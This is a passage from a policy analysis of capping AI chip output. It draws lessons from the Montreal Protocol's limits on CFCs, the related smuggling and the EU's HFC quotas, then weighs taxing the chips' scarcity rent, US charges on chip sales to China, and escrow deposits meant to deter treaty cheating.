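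Hardware limits would eventually stop working if efficiency kept improving. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Suppose training such a model took 10^26 operations today and a gaming card could do 10^14 useful operations per second. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, then after about six years a single card with enough memory could train the model within a year. If it improved threefold each year, reaching that point would take more than nine years.

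Governments that also wanted to slow algorithmic progress could limit the computing that companies use for research. Tadepalli's analysis supports such limits because it attributes more than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration to causes other than AI's direct help, mainly the growth in research computing. The AI Futures Project suggests that developers use at least 70 percent of their computing to serve customers, which would have a similar effect. Inspectors would then have to distinguish research from computing for customers inside a data center, which is harder than counting chips at a factory.

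## Learning from caps on ozone-depleting chemicals and their substitutes

Most of the limits described so far covered one country or region, but since 1989 a worldwide production limit has applied to the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which once cooled refrigerators and cars, cleaned circuit boards and expanded plastic foam. Worldwide emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals have fallen by more than 95 percent, but governments had to deal with windfall profits and smuggling.

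### What the Montreal Protocol limited

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It first froze CFC production in developed countries at the 1986 level and required them to halve it within about ten years. Members later tightened the schedule, and developed countries ended nearly all production by 1996. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person had ten more years to comply, according to a Clinton White House summary. They froze production in 1999 and had to end it by 2010.

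The treaty weights each chemical by the harm it does to ozone, much as H100-equivalents weight chips by speed. A company may make more of one chemical and less of another in the same group if the weighted total stays within the limit. The treaty also limits each country's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports.

Neither limit covers gas that people already own, so owners could keep using old stocks and companies could keep trading recycled gas. Two lawyers who studied how the United States enforced its CFC rules trace much of the later smuggling to this gap (Pasfield and Paeffgen, 2013, *How to Enforce a Carbon Tax*).

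### Free allowances and a $7.2 billion windfall

In August 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave free tradable allowances to the five American producers and to importers, in proportion to their 1986 business. The EPA estimated that producers could gain $7.2 billion as prices rose, according to the Los Angeles Times article *EPA Urges Curbs on Profits From Ozone Treaty*. Du Pont, the largest producer, said that it expected no windfall and that taking one away would slow its work on substitutes.

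The EPA feared that CFC producers would have a reason to delay substitutes if they kept the scarcity rent. The same companies were developing the substitutes, and a good one would lower the price of every pound of CFC they still sold. Delay would earn them nothing if the government took the rent.

In *Comments of the Staff of the Bureau of Economics* (1988), economists at the Federal Trade Commission recommended auctioning allowances. They also said a producer might gain little from free allowances if its average costs rise as output falls, if it can't recover what it spent on factories, or if buyers are very sensitive to price. They didn't know whether any of these conditions held for CFCs. The first two apply to a chip foundry, which has to spread the cost of an expensive factory over the output it is allowed.

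The EPA had rejected an auction because only Congress can levy taxes, and a court might have treated an auction or a large fee as a tax. Hembra (1989), an official at Congress's audit office, warned in *EPA's Safety Assessment of Substitutes for Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* that if an auction replaced the allowances and a court then struck it down, the United States might fail to comply with the treaty. Hembra suggested that Congress pass a law instead.

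### The American tax of 1990

Congress passed a tax that took effect on January 1, 1990, six months after the production freeze. The tax on each sale was

*tax = base rate × ozone-depletion factor × pounds*

The factor for the most common CFCs is one. The base rates and the revenue for 1992 and 1993 come from Boroshok's *Environmental Excise Taxes, Focusing on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals, 1993*, an article for the US tax authority. The revenue for 1990 and 1994 comes from the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, an American nonprofit.

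| Year | Base rate per pound | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | $1.37 | $360 million |
| 1992 | $1.67 | $580 million |
| 1993 | $3.35 | $757 million |
| 1994 | $4.35 | over $1 billion |
| 1995 | $5.35 | $515 million |

Tax revenue halved in 1995 even though the rate rose, because the phase-out was nearly complete. Over the five years in the table, the tax raised more than $3.2 billion, a large part of the windfall the EPA had expected, although the EPA's estimate assumed slower cuts.

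Companies could not avoid a tax increase by stocking up beforehand, because they paid the difference between the old rate and the new one on stocks they held on January 1. They could not avoid the tax by importing products made with CFCs either, because importers paid tax on those products even if no CFCs remained in them. The tax on imported products raised $80 million in 1993, almost half of it from electronics, whose makers used a CFC as a cleaning solvent.

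The tax started at $1.37 a pound, about twice the price of the CFCs themselves, which suggests that they sold for about 70 cents a pound before tax. Its effect on what buyers paid depended on how scarce the allowances had made CFCs. If scarcity alone would have raised the price to $3, the tax would have left it at $3 and taken $1.37 of the producers' gain on each pound. If scarcity would have raised it only to $1, the tax would have pushed it to about $2.07, and buyers would have used less than the allowances permitted.

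Hoerner finds in *Tax tools for protecting the atmosphere* that the tax helped to cut production well below what the treaty required, which fits the second case. Economists still debate how much of the fall was due to the tax and how much to the allowances.

### Smuggled refrigerant in Miami

While the United States was phasing out CFCs, factories in developing countries could still make them legally, and millions of American cars still needed CFC-12 for their air conditioners. In the mid-1990s, only cocaine smuggling was bigger in the port of Miami. In January 1997, smugglers paid as little as $2 a pound for CFC-12 abroad and sold it for up to ten times as much, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Authorities Try to Put Freon Black Market on Ice*. The tax that year was $6.25 a pound under the schedule Congress had set, so it accounts for at most about a third of the $18 gap.

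At first, CFC smugglers hardly had to hide anything. The EPA checked that companies with allowances stayed within them, but it didn't know who else was importing. The Customs Service knew who was importing but had never heard of the phase-out. Pasfield and Paeffgen report that a customs officer in Miami learned about it while having a car air conditioner repaired. Alarmed by how much CFC was entering the port, the officer called the EPA, which confirmed that many importers had no allowances.

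Nobody seems to have measured the whole trade in smuggled CFCs reliably. Pasfield and Paeffgen write of hundreds of thousands of pounds of CFCs, but a single case was that large. Zagaris (1996), in *Miami Person Pleads Guilty in Smuggling CFCs*, reports that a Miami resident extradited from Costa Rica pleaded guilty in 1996 to evading the tax and to conspiracy in the smuggling of 285 tons, or 570,000 pounds. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Miami Grand Jury Indicts Smugglers of Ozone-Depleting CFCs* reports that the first indictment for CFC smuggling under the Clean Air Act concerned 100 tons.

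Once customs officers knew the rules, smugglers began to use the exemption for recycled gas. Anyone could import unlimited amounts of used CFCs, and an officer couldn't tell used gas from new without an investigation in the exporting country. In 1997 China shipped halon 1301, a fire-fighting chemical, to the United States, and the papers for nearly all of it described it as recycled. But the only plant in China that could recycle it was too small to have produced so much. The exporters had mixed in new halon and divided the shipments among many companies, and the scheme lasted about a year.

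Other smugglers described full cylinders as empty, or declared that a shipment was bound for South America and then unloaded it in Spain. In one such case the South American buyer didn't exist.

Enforcement made smuggling harder. By 1997 smugglers were moving from Miami to the Mexican border. In 2000 a Florida man tried to bring in 2,700 pounds of CFCs, in about 90 cylinders, in hidden compartments on a boat, according to EPA's *Florida Man Pleads Guilty to CFC Smuggling Charges* (2000). That was less than 0.5% of the 285 tons in the earlier case. One case proves little, but hiding cylinders on a boat costs much more than filling in a false form.

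The smuggling trade also faded because people eventually replaced their old cars with new ones that used a different coolant. Few owners converted their old cars. A conversion cost about $250, while CFC-12 cost $20 a pound. If a refill took three pounds, it cost only $60, so an owner would have needed more than four refills before a conversion paid off. Smuggled gas helped keep refills cheap, and Minnesota Daily's *Government cracks down on CFC smuggling* reports that the head of the EPA complained it was delaying the switch.

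### Paying others to stop

Developing countries wanted help with the cost of giving up cheap chemicals. Since 1991 developed countries have paid into the Multilateral Fund, which covers the extra cost of complying, such as converting a refrigerator factory to another gas. The fund had $160 million for its first three years and has $965 million for 2024 to 2026. Its budgets total $6.2 billion over 36 years. The fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports $4.5 billion in grants for 10,584 projects in 144 countries, or about $425,000 per project.

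The American tax alone could have paid for the fund several times over in the early years. It raised more in 1993 than the fund's budget for the next three years, but the money went into the general federal budget.

Russia counted as a developed country under the treaty, so it couldn't draw on the fund. It made about 10 percent of the world's ozone-depleting chemicals in 1992 and was the main supplier to its neighbors, according to the Global Environment Facility's Independent Evaluation Office. World Bank figures show that Russian output fell from 118,000 tonnes in 1990 to about 12,000 in 1998. But the country's seven producers could still make about 140,000 tonnes a year, according to edie's *West to pay Russia to close down ozone depleting plants*. Smugglers supplying the American market bought some of their CFCs in Russia.

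In October 2000 the World Bank agreed to pay $26.2 million to close all seven Russian factories that made ozone-depleting chemicals, which had almost half of the world's remaining capacity, according to India Environment Portal's *West pays Russia to close ozone destroying plants* (2000). Ten governments and the Global Environment Facility supplied the money. The companies received it only after confirmation that their factories had closed, and the Bank planned five years of monitoring, according to edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances*.

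Donors paid about 19 cents per kilogram of yearly capacity to close the factories, or $2.17 per kilogram of what the factories actually made in 1998. Closure was cheap because the factories were running at less than a tenth of their capacity. Most of the fall in Russian output had come before the payments, so the donors mainly bought an assurance that the idle factories would not start up again.

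### Europe's quotas for the substitutes

Many users replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't harm the ozone layer but do warm the climate. The European Union has limited HFC sales since 2015 and counts each gas by its warming effect, in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. It gave away the quotas, largely in proportion to past sales. Newcomers can apply for a share, but the European Commission requires three years' experience in trading chemicals or servicing equipment.

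The limit hardly affected prices until the EU prepared to cut supply by 37 percent in 2018. Prices then peaked at 6 to 13 times their 2015 level, according to *Europe's most chilling crime*, a report by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. If demand otherwise stayed the same, the formula used for chips gives an elasticity of only about 0.2. The true figure is probably higher, because buyers who feared a shortage likely stocked up.

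Even so, a planner who had prepared for demand elasticities between 0.5 and 2 would have been badly surprised by HFC prices. Chip buyers should respond more to price than HFC buyers did, because coolant is a small part of its buyers' costs and chips are a larger part of theirs.

Smugglers responded within months. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA) compared customs records with what companies had reported to the EU and found unreported imports equal to 8.7 percent of the quota in 2017. For 2018 the figure was up to 16.1 percent, according to VASA's *EIA shines a light on illegal refrigerant*. Errors in customs records could explain some of the difference, and the estimates come from a group that campaigns for stricter rules. But 72 percent of respondents to the EIA's industry survey said they had seen or been offered HFCs in illegal disposable cylinders.

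Nordot reports that the group estimated in 2021 that illegal imports equaled 20 to 30 percent of the legal trade. Many of the smugglers hold licenses. One of the group's campaigners said that a licensed company can import more than its quota, and that this is very hard to prove.

HFC supply still fell by 47 percent under the cap between 2015 and 2019, measured by warming effect, according to an official evaluation cited in the European Union's 2024 regulation. In 2024, sales were 1 percent below the quota, according to Refindustry's *EU reports 37% drop in HFCs placed on market in 2024*. Both figures depend on companies' own reports, so they leave out smuggled gas.

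Under the 2024 regulation, companies pay €3 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent for quotas from 2026 on, 11 years after the free quotas began. For a gas that warms the climate 2,000 times as much as carbon dioxide, this adds €6 per kilogram. A charge of €3 per tonne would have raised about €300 million on the 2018 quota. Because the charge is fixed, companies keep whatever a quota is worth above €3 per tonne. If a company doesn't pay, its quota goes free of charge to companies that did, according to ChemLinked's *EU unveils new F-gases regulation*.

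The EU also avoided the American mistake with recycled gas. It exempts only HFCs recycled inside the EU and counts recycled gas from abroad toward the quota, according to *F-Gas Regulation*, a guide from an industry body.

### How far the comparison with chips goes

CFCs were easier to give up than AI chips would be. Many American industries found replacements sooner or more cheaply than they had expected, according to the World Resources Institute's *Ozone Protection in the United States*. As new cars and refrigerators used substitutes, demand for CFCs fell and the black market shrank. Demand for AI chips keeps growing, so a black market in them would probably not fade by itself, and governments would have to keep enforcing the cap for as long as it lasted.

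Chips are also worth far more to smugglers by weight than coolants are. *Former Miami Resident Sentenced for Smuggling Illegal Refrigerant*, from the US Attorney's Office in southern Florida, describes a man who received 15 months in prison for conspiring to import more than 300,000 kilograms of HCFC-22, another restricted coolant. The gas was worth a little over $1.5 million, about half the price of one B300 server in Shenzhen in December 2026.

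Compensation would also cost more. The Multilateral Fund's total budget since 1991 is less than 2 percent of the rent the example cap would add in one year. Russia closed its factories making ozone-depleting chemicals in return for $26.2 million, but they had little work and far less military importance than chip factories.

Chips do have two advantages for inspectors. Far fewer factories can make them, and inspectors can identify each one. New CFC-12 is chemically the same as recycled CFC-12, so officials had to rely on paperwork to tell them apart. A chip can carry a unique number that the factory records, and an inspector who finds it in a data center can check whether it was made within the quota. Such a register would make it harder to pass off new chips as used ones, as happened with Chinese halon, provided that cheats couldn't copy valid numbers.

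Many of the mistakes made under the caps on chemicals had little to do with chemistry, so a chip authority could repeat them. It should give customs officers the list of quota holders before the cap begins, inspect licensed companies as closely as unlicensed ones, and check imports of used chips against the register from the first day. Governments that intend to charge for quotas should make sure they have the legal power to do so before they hand any out. The United States began taxing the windfall from quotas six months after its freeze started, while the EU let quota holders keep it for 11 years.

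The treaty's staggered deadlines would be the most dangerous feature to copy. For years, CFCs were legal to make in some countries and scarce in others, which gave smugglers the same opportunity that American export controls give chip smugglers in China. Developing countries probably would not have joined without the later deadlines. Only a few countries can make advanced AI chips, so a chip treaty could more easily set one starting date for all of them and offer other countries money or access to computing instead of extra years of production.

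## Taxing the scarcity rent to pay for compliance

The scarcity rent is the obvious source for any money that a treaty offered its members. In the running example, the cap raises the price of a chip by $40,000. A tax of that amount on 10 million chips would bring in $400 billion a year.

### Why the tax would fall on sellers

A tax on an ordinary product usually raises its price, because makers who would have to absorb the tax produce less. Under a binding cap, makers already sell less than they would like, so the whole tax comes out of their gains and the price stays the same. At $80,000 per chip, buyers want exactly the 10 million chips that makers may sell. If makers charged $90,000 to pass on part of the tax, buyers would want only 8.9 million, leaving 1.1 million unsold. A competing maker still earns $30,000 on a chip after paying the tax, so it would rather cut its price than keep the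 chip, and the price would return to $80,000.

Sellers would still have reason to object to a $40,000 tax. The industry earned $600 billion a year before the cap and would earn $700 billion under it, but the tax would reduce that to $300 billion. A tax of only $10,000 would cancel the industry's gain from the cap. Governments could charge much more than that without stopping production, but makers who might have tolerated the cap would then oppose it.

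### When the tax would reach buyers

The argument depends on the cap being what limits sales. Suppose demand weakened until buyers would pay only $45,000 each for 10 million chips. After a fixed $40,000 tax, makers would receive $5,000 for a chip that costs $10,000 to produce. If the elasticity of demand is one, they would cut output to 9 million chips and the price would rise to $50,000. The tax would then limit output instead of the cap, and buyers would pay part of it.

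Makers with a lot of market power could cause the same problem even when demand is strong. With the conduct number used earlier to describe how far sellers hold back output, the largest tax that leaves the price unchanged is

*price under the cap × (1 − conduct number ÷ elasticity) − production cost*

A competitive industry has a conduct number of zero, so the limit is $70,000. But if the 75 percent margin in the example comes entirely from market power, the conduct number is 0.75 at an elasticity of one, and the limit is $10,000. Under a $40,000 tax, designers would then prefer to sell 4 million chips at $200,000 each, or as close to that as the backstop price allowed. Nvidia charged less than buyers would have paid in 2026, so it might not cut sales and raise prices that far. Governments could avoid this risk by charging for the quota instead of the chip. A designer with a quota of 2 million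 chips would owe $80 billion whether or not it made them, so it would have no reason to leave part of the quota unused.

A very high tax could also discourage investment. Nvidia spent 7.4 percent of its revenue on research and development in the quarter to July 2026. The same share of the industry's $800 billion revenue in the example would be about $59 billion a year. A $40,000 tax would leave makers with five times that, but a $65,000 tax would leave them with $50 billion, too little to pay for research. Governments that want to slow AI might not mind, though they would also lose improvements that make chips cheaper to run.

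As long as the lawful price stayed at $80,000, the tax would give buyers no more reason to turn to illegal chips. Secret producers would not pay the tax, but they would earn the same $70,000 per chip as before. Illegal factories would have to add 6 million chips a year before the price fell to $50,000, at which lawful makers could only just pay the tax, and by then the cap would have failed anyway. A tax in only some countries would be more dangerous, because makers would try to sell through the others. All the producing countries would therefore have to charge about the same tax.

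### Four ways to collect the money

The next table compares first-year revenue from four charges, in billions of dollars, assuming that makers use their whole quota. The auction figures assume that makers bid the full rise in price but keep their old margin. The rental levy takes the whole rise in rents on the 30 million chips in use after one year.

| Charge | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
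|---|---|---|---|
| Tax of $40,000 per chip | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Auction of permits | 1,200 | 400 | 166 |
| Tax of 50% on profits | 750 | 350 | 233 |
| Levy on the rise in rents | 373 | 160 | 74 |

A per-chip tax is the easiest to run, since inspectors count the chips anyway, but it is also the most likely to be set at the wrong level. If the elasticity of demand is one half, the tax leaves two thirds of the added rent with sellers, while the same tax takes more than twice the added rent if the elasticity is two.

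Auction revenue rises and falls with the scarcity rent, so no one has to forecast the rent. But chip designers with market power might bid for fewer permits to keep permit prices down, and the auction could then raise much less than the table shows. Letting cloud companies and other chip buyers bid too would reduce this risk.

A tax on profits gives makers no reason to sell fewer chips, because the output that earns the most before tax also earns the most after it. But companies can move profits to countries with lower taxes, and officials would have to separate profit caused by the cap from profit from making better products. Ordinary taxes would already recover some of the gain. Nvidia's income tax was about 17 percent of its profit in the quarter ending in July. At that rate, the industry would pay about $17 billion on the extra $100 billion it earned under the cap.

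A levy on rentals would raise little at first because rents rise slowly. By the fourth year, when rents in the earlier example reach 2.7 times their uncapped level, it could raise $1.6 trillion. Like the levy on existing chips, it would also cover chips bought before the cap. But many owners use their own chips, so tax officials would have to estimate what those chips could earn. Governments also couldn't collect both this levy and the per-chip tax in full. A buyer who expected to lose the whole rise in rents to the levy would pay only about $40,000 for a new chip, so the seller would have no scarcity rent left to tax.

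A sensible design would charge for quotas, by auction if there were enough bidders, and use a rental levy only for chips already in use when the cap began.

### The American charge on sales to China

No government taxes capped chip output, but the United States has twice claimed a share of restricted chip sales. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay 15 percent of their revenue from two weaker chips, the H20 and the MI308, in return for licenses to sell them in China. President Trump had first asked for 20 percent, according to the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the deal a "beta test" for other industries (Gordon 2025, *U.S.-China chip war*).

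The 15 percent share was barely formalized in law. Later that month, Nvidia's finance chief told investors that the government had an "expectation" of receiving the money but had published no regulation requiring it, according to Fortune (2025). In December, AMD's chief executive said the company was ready to pay, according to investingLive's *AMD ready to ship licensed AI chips to China* (2025).

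The charge on the more powerful H200 has a firmer legal basis. Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the chip to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent, which he called a tariff (ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026)). In January the Commerce Department made it possible to license these sales, and Trump imposed a 25 percent import tariff on certain advanced chips, including the H200 and AMD's MI325X. He imposed it under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which covers imports that threaten national security, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026).

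The United States can charge an import tariff on chips made in Taiwan and sold in China because its export rule requires a US laboratory to test them first. The importer pays the tariff when the chips enter the country, before they go on to China. CNAS suggests that this detour may be a way around the Constitution's ban on export taxes.

That ban, in Article I, reads: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The law professor Ilya Somin argues in an essay for the Cato Institute that the 15 percent share plainly violates it. The Supreme Court allows fees that pay for a government service, but Nvidia and AMD received no such service. The court also allows a general income tax to cover export earnings, but this charge singled out two companies' exports. Somin thinks the companies' consent doesn't matter, because otherwise the government could demand a tax in return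 for almost any decision it is free to make. Reason's *Trump Administration Plans To Tax More American Companies on Overseas Sales* (2025) suggested that the arrangement might survive in court. Somin doubted that a court would hear the case soon, because a plaintiff must show an injury and the two injured companies had accepted the deal.

A tax on all capped chips would face less legal risk. In 1904 the Supreme Court upheld a manufacturing tax on cheese even though the maker intended to export the cheese, because the tax applied to all cheese of that kind. A chip tax that applied regardless of destination would probably be upheld for the same reason, provided Congress passed it.

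### How little money came in

One Wall Street firm expected the 15 percent share to raise about $2 billion, according to the Tax Policy Center. Nvidia sold only about $60 million of H20s under the new licenses, so the government's share would have been $9 million, and it is unclear whether Nvidia paid it.

The H200 brought in more, but sales started slowly. A Commerce official told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of AI chips had arrived in China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In the quarter to July, shipments of these chips to China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue, or under $890 million. In the next quarter Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If the tariff applied to the full sale price,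 Nvidia owed about $600 million for the later quarter and at most about $820 million for both. Neither the company nor the government seems to have published the actual sum.

China's own import restrictions limited the sales more than the tariff did. Nvidia stopped shipping in November and left these sales out of its forecast. The tariff remains in place but raises no revenue from Nvidia while these shipments are stopped.

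The tariff provides one piece of evidence about who pays. Nvidia told investors that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its customers and didn't expect to. That fits the theory, but a binding cap wasn't the cause, because Nvidia couldn't sell all the H200s it had American licenses for. It had surplus chips, for which it had already taken a $400 million charge. Like a seller under a binding cap, a seller with unsold stock has a fixed quantity to sell, and it may accept a lower return to get rid of it. Nvidia adds that its prices generally don't follow short-term changes in its costs, so two quarters of evidence may not show who would pay a permanent tax.

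### What a compliance payment must achieve

A payment to a state must make joining the treaty better than staying out, and it must also make complying better than cheating after joining. The same sum may not achieve both. The second condition is usually harder to meet for a country that can make chips.

Suppose a state could gain $70 billion by letting its factories secretly make a million extra chips, ignoring the small fall in price they would cause. If inspectors have an 80 percent chance of discovering this, the earlier formula for penalties without seizure shows that the state must stand to lose at least

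*$70 billion ÷ 0.8 = $87.5 billion*

At a 25 percent chance of detection the sum is $280 billion, and at 10 percent it is $700 billion, more than the tax raises in a year. So money can't replace good inspections, though it can support them.

Inspectors also make mistakes. If they wrongly accuse an honest state 2 percent of the time, honesty costs that state an average of about $1.8 billion a year in lost payments. The sum at stake must then be slightly larger, because what deters is the difference between the two probabilities:

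*$70 billion ÷ (0.80 − 0.02) ≈ $89.7 billion*

Only payments that the state hasn't yet received can deter it from cheating. Payments of $11.3 billion a year for ten years are worth $87.5 billion at the start, at an interest rate of 5 percent. Halfway through, the remaining payments are worth only $49 billion, which is less than the state would gain by cheating. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander regards the collapse of the deal as the biggest risk of moving too slowly, and cites the nuclear agreement with Iran, which he says barely lasted two years. A government that expected a treaty to collapse soon would give little weight to payments due years later.

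### Escrow, bonds and payment in chips

Escrow solves the problem of shrinking payments. A neutral institution would hold $87.5 billion in a state's name, pay out the interest each year, and release the principal after the treaty ended and inspectors had finished checking past production. If inspectors proved a violation, the state would lose the deposit. At 5 percent interest, the state would receive about $4.4 billion a year for complying. Deposits for five producing states would total $437.5 billion, just over one year of tax revenue.

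The state must own the deposit. If the money went back to a common fund when the treaty ended, a cheater would lose only its future interest. The institution holding the deposit would also need to be able to resist pressure from the depositor, who would in turn need to trust it not to take the money for any reason other than cheating. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine. The freeze showed that a state can lose money it keeps abroad, and it probably made China less willing to deposit any.

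A bond works the same way, except that the state deposits its own money. It deters violations as well as an escrowed payment of the same size, but gives a state no reason to join. Rich countries that wanted the cap for their own safety might accept bonds, while others would need someone to give them the deposit.

States could also be paid in chips, but this would cost as much as paying them in money. A chip costs only $10,000 to make, but output is fixed, so each chip given to a state is one that another buyer would have paid $80,000 for. A gift of a million chips therefore costs $80 billion.

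The better reason to pay with computing is that some governments want it more than money. But treaty members can't easily take back chips they have delivered, and those chips would help a state that later broke the agreement. Access to chips in another country's data centers is easier to cut off. At the first-year rent of $21,300 per chip, before running costs, access to a million chips is worth about $21 billion a year, so a state would need just over four years of guaranteed access to have $87.5 billion at stake. It would need less time if rents rose as expected. The state would have to trust its host, which could read its data or cut off its access in an unrelated dispute.

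### Who has a claim on the revenue

The revenue would not be enough to compensate everyone who loses, so governments would have to choose whose losses to cover. At an elasticity of one, buyers lose about $555 billion a year, counting both the higher price of the chips they get and the value of those they give up. Compensating the makers in full for the cap and the tax would cost another $300 billion.

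| Claimant | Basis of the claim | Cost in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Five producing states | deposits that deter cheating | $437.5 billion once |
| Chip designers | profit lost after the tax | $240 billion a year |
| TSMC and memory makers | profit lost on unsold wafers and memory | $60 billion a year |
| Countries without chips | higher prices and help with inspections | open to negotiation |
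| The public | an equal share of a public gain | $400 billion a year, if it gets everything |

Producing states have the most leverage, since a cap can't work without them. They could also keep any tax they collect. If every government taxed the designers based in its country, most of the $400 billion would go to the United States, and Taiwan and South Korea would have idle factories and little revenue. The treaty would have to set each country's share before anyone collected the tax.

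Designers have a weak claim to full compensation. Free quotas would earn them $160 billion a year before the tax, and repaying the tax would leave little point in collecting it. TSMC and the memory makers have a stronger case because they would lose sales at any tax rate. Governments could cover all of their lost profit in the first year and a fifth less each year after that. This would cost $180 billion over five years, or 9 percent of the tax revenue, and give the companies time to find other uses for their factories. Governments should base the payments on capacity that existed before negotiations began, to keep the cost from growing.

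Countries that neither make nor own many chips have little bargaining power, but a company could hide illegal chips on their territory, so everyone else would benefit from paying them to admit inspectors. A tenth of the tax revenue, $40 billion a year, would be more than six times the total that the Montreal Protocol's fund for developing countries has budgeted over 36 years.

The public's claim to the rent is that the law creates it. Divided equally among about 8.2 billion people, $400 billion a year comes to $49 each. If only Americans shared it, each would get nearly $1,200. Valenti's *The Intelligence Dividend* proposes a dividend funded by a much smaller charge, about half a cent per chip-hour. On 30 million chips in constant use, that would raise $1.3 billion a year, or 16 cents per person worldwide. A $40,000 tax per chip, spread over four years of constant use, is about $1.14 an hour,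 more than 200 times Valenti's charge.

### What Plan A would share

Plan A would compensate joining states mostly with computing and AI services. Alexander writes that other countries would follow the rules in return for data centers on their territory, access to the AI models and a share of the wealth those models create. According to Hamamoto's summary, Plan A would leave 45 percent of the world's computing power to countries other than the United States and China. Under the example cap, that share would be 4.5 million chips a year, worth $360 billion.

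Alexander calls these benefits a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI by itself. That seems too relaxed for a plan that depends on factories in Taiwan and memory from South Korea, although he expects Washington to keep its allies in line. A critic of the AI Futures Project objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would see what chips were doing but gives no procedure for making decisions. Without one, it is unclear who would settle a dispute over shares or decide that a state had forfeited its share.

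The plan also includes a citizens' dividend, a yearly payment to every person, because AI would be able to do most office jobs. The dividend grows with the amount of computing produced, from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after a large adjustment for falling prices. According to Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*, governments would fund the dividend by auctioning permits for scarce automation capacity.

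Paying every American $25,000 would cost about $8.5 trillion a year, more than 20 times the revenue in the example. At $1.6 million each, the cost would be more than four times what the world now produces in a year. Plan A can promise these sums only because it forecasts that the economy will grow by double- and even triple-digit percentages each year. A government that capped chip output to keep AI from advancing that far couldn't finance a similar dividend from the rent.

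### Compensation if the industry shut down

After the AI Futures Project published the scenario, a reader asked why governments shouldn't dismantle the whole chip supply chain instead. The reader conceded that share prices would crash and that compensating the companies would be expensive. A respondent said the idea was plausibly as good as Plan A, but worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain a much larger advantage if most of the world's other chips had been destroyed. The respondent did not address compensation.

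Buying out the chip companies would be very expensive. Nvidia's shares peaked at about $239 in October 2026, and the company has since lost more than $2 trillion in value, according to ABC News. With about 24 billion shares, it would still be worth up to $3.8 trillion. Buying Nvidia at that price would take more than nine years of revenue from the example tax, and TSMC, the memory makers and ASML would have to be paid too. A tax on new chips raises nothing once production stops, so the money would have to come from other taxpayers.

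Governments could pay less by compensating owners only for factories and equipment, not for expected profits. Investors would fight that in court, and if a government announced the policy early, companies would stop investing at once. A government that wants a complete halt might welcome that.

### Whether revenue would tempt governments to allow more chips

Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, a critic of the American deals, warned that such a deal shows China and American allies that US security principles are "negotiable for the right fee", as Gordon reported. The Tax Policy Center added that a government sharing a company's revenue might favor that company over its competitors, and that firms could use political influence to win exemptions. Governments that earned $40,000 from every chip would likewise have a financial reason to raise the cap.

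That reason would be stronger under some forms of the tax than others. The next table gives yearly revenue in billions of dollars for a fixed tax and for a tax that takes the whole rise in price above $40,000.

| Chips allowed | Fixed tax of $40,000 | Tax on the price rise, elasticity 1 | Tax on the price rise, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 360 | 440 | 177 |
| 10 million | 400 | 400 | 166 |
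| 11 million | 440 | 360 | 153 |
| 12 million | 480 | 320 | 140 |

Allowing another million chips raises $40 billion under a fixed tax, but reduces revenue under an auction or a tax that follows the price, because every permit becomes worth less. Those two systems would therefore give governments a financial reason to make the cap too tight. People who fear AI may consider that the safer mistake, but it would make chips more expensive for everyone who needs them.

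The American experience is weak evidence for the objection. Washington signaled in July 2025 that it would license the H20, before it agreed on a payment with Nvidia, and an analyst quoted by Gordon described the 15 percent as an add-on. The prospect of revenue also didn't stop the government from going ahead with a stricter rule on foreign data centers in November 2026, which the investment bank Jefferies expected to cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in revenue the following year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). But the government was earning less than $1 billion from the arrangement, and $400 billion a year would be harder to ignore.

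Plan A's dividend would tempt voters in the same way, because it rises with the amount of computing. Under a cap, a dividend tied to the value of permits would be safer. Governments could also give the job of setting the limit to a body that receives none of the money.

### Whether payments would invite threats to leave

A state that is paid to comply may threaten to stop unless it gets more. Escrow makes some of these threats not credible. A state with $87.5 billion on deposit would lose all of it by leaving openly, and a million extra chips wouldn't earn that back. But a state that left openly could make far more chips than that. If it added 3 million to the world's 10 million, the price would fall to about $61,500, and the state would still earn about $155 billion a year on the extra chips. Since that exceeds the deposit, only a threat to withhold machines, memory or materials as well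 could deter the state from leaving.

In 1994, the United States agreed to supply North Korea with fuel oil and help build two reactors in return for a freeze on plutonium production. The freeze lasted about eight years, until the agreement collapsed over a secret uranium program. North Korea lost the fuel and the reactors, but it evidently valued them less than a bomb. A government that saw AI chips as a military necessity might likewise give up payments for compliance.

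Payments can also reward countries for becoming a threat. Under a climate program of the 2000s, chemical factories earned credits for destroying a potent greenhouse gas that they produced as waste, and some appear to have produced more of it to earn more credits. A country without a chip industry might likewise start building a chip factory so that others would pay it to stop. A treaty could discourage this by setting payments with a formula based on each country's capacity before the talks began, and by barring members from renegotiating their shares individually. The formula would need a review date, because a country that later developed its own lithography machines would have more to gain from cheating, and its old deposit would no longer be large enough to deter it.
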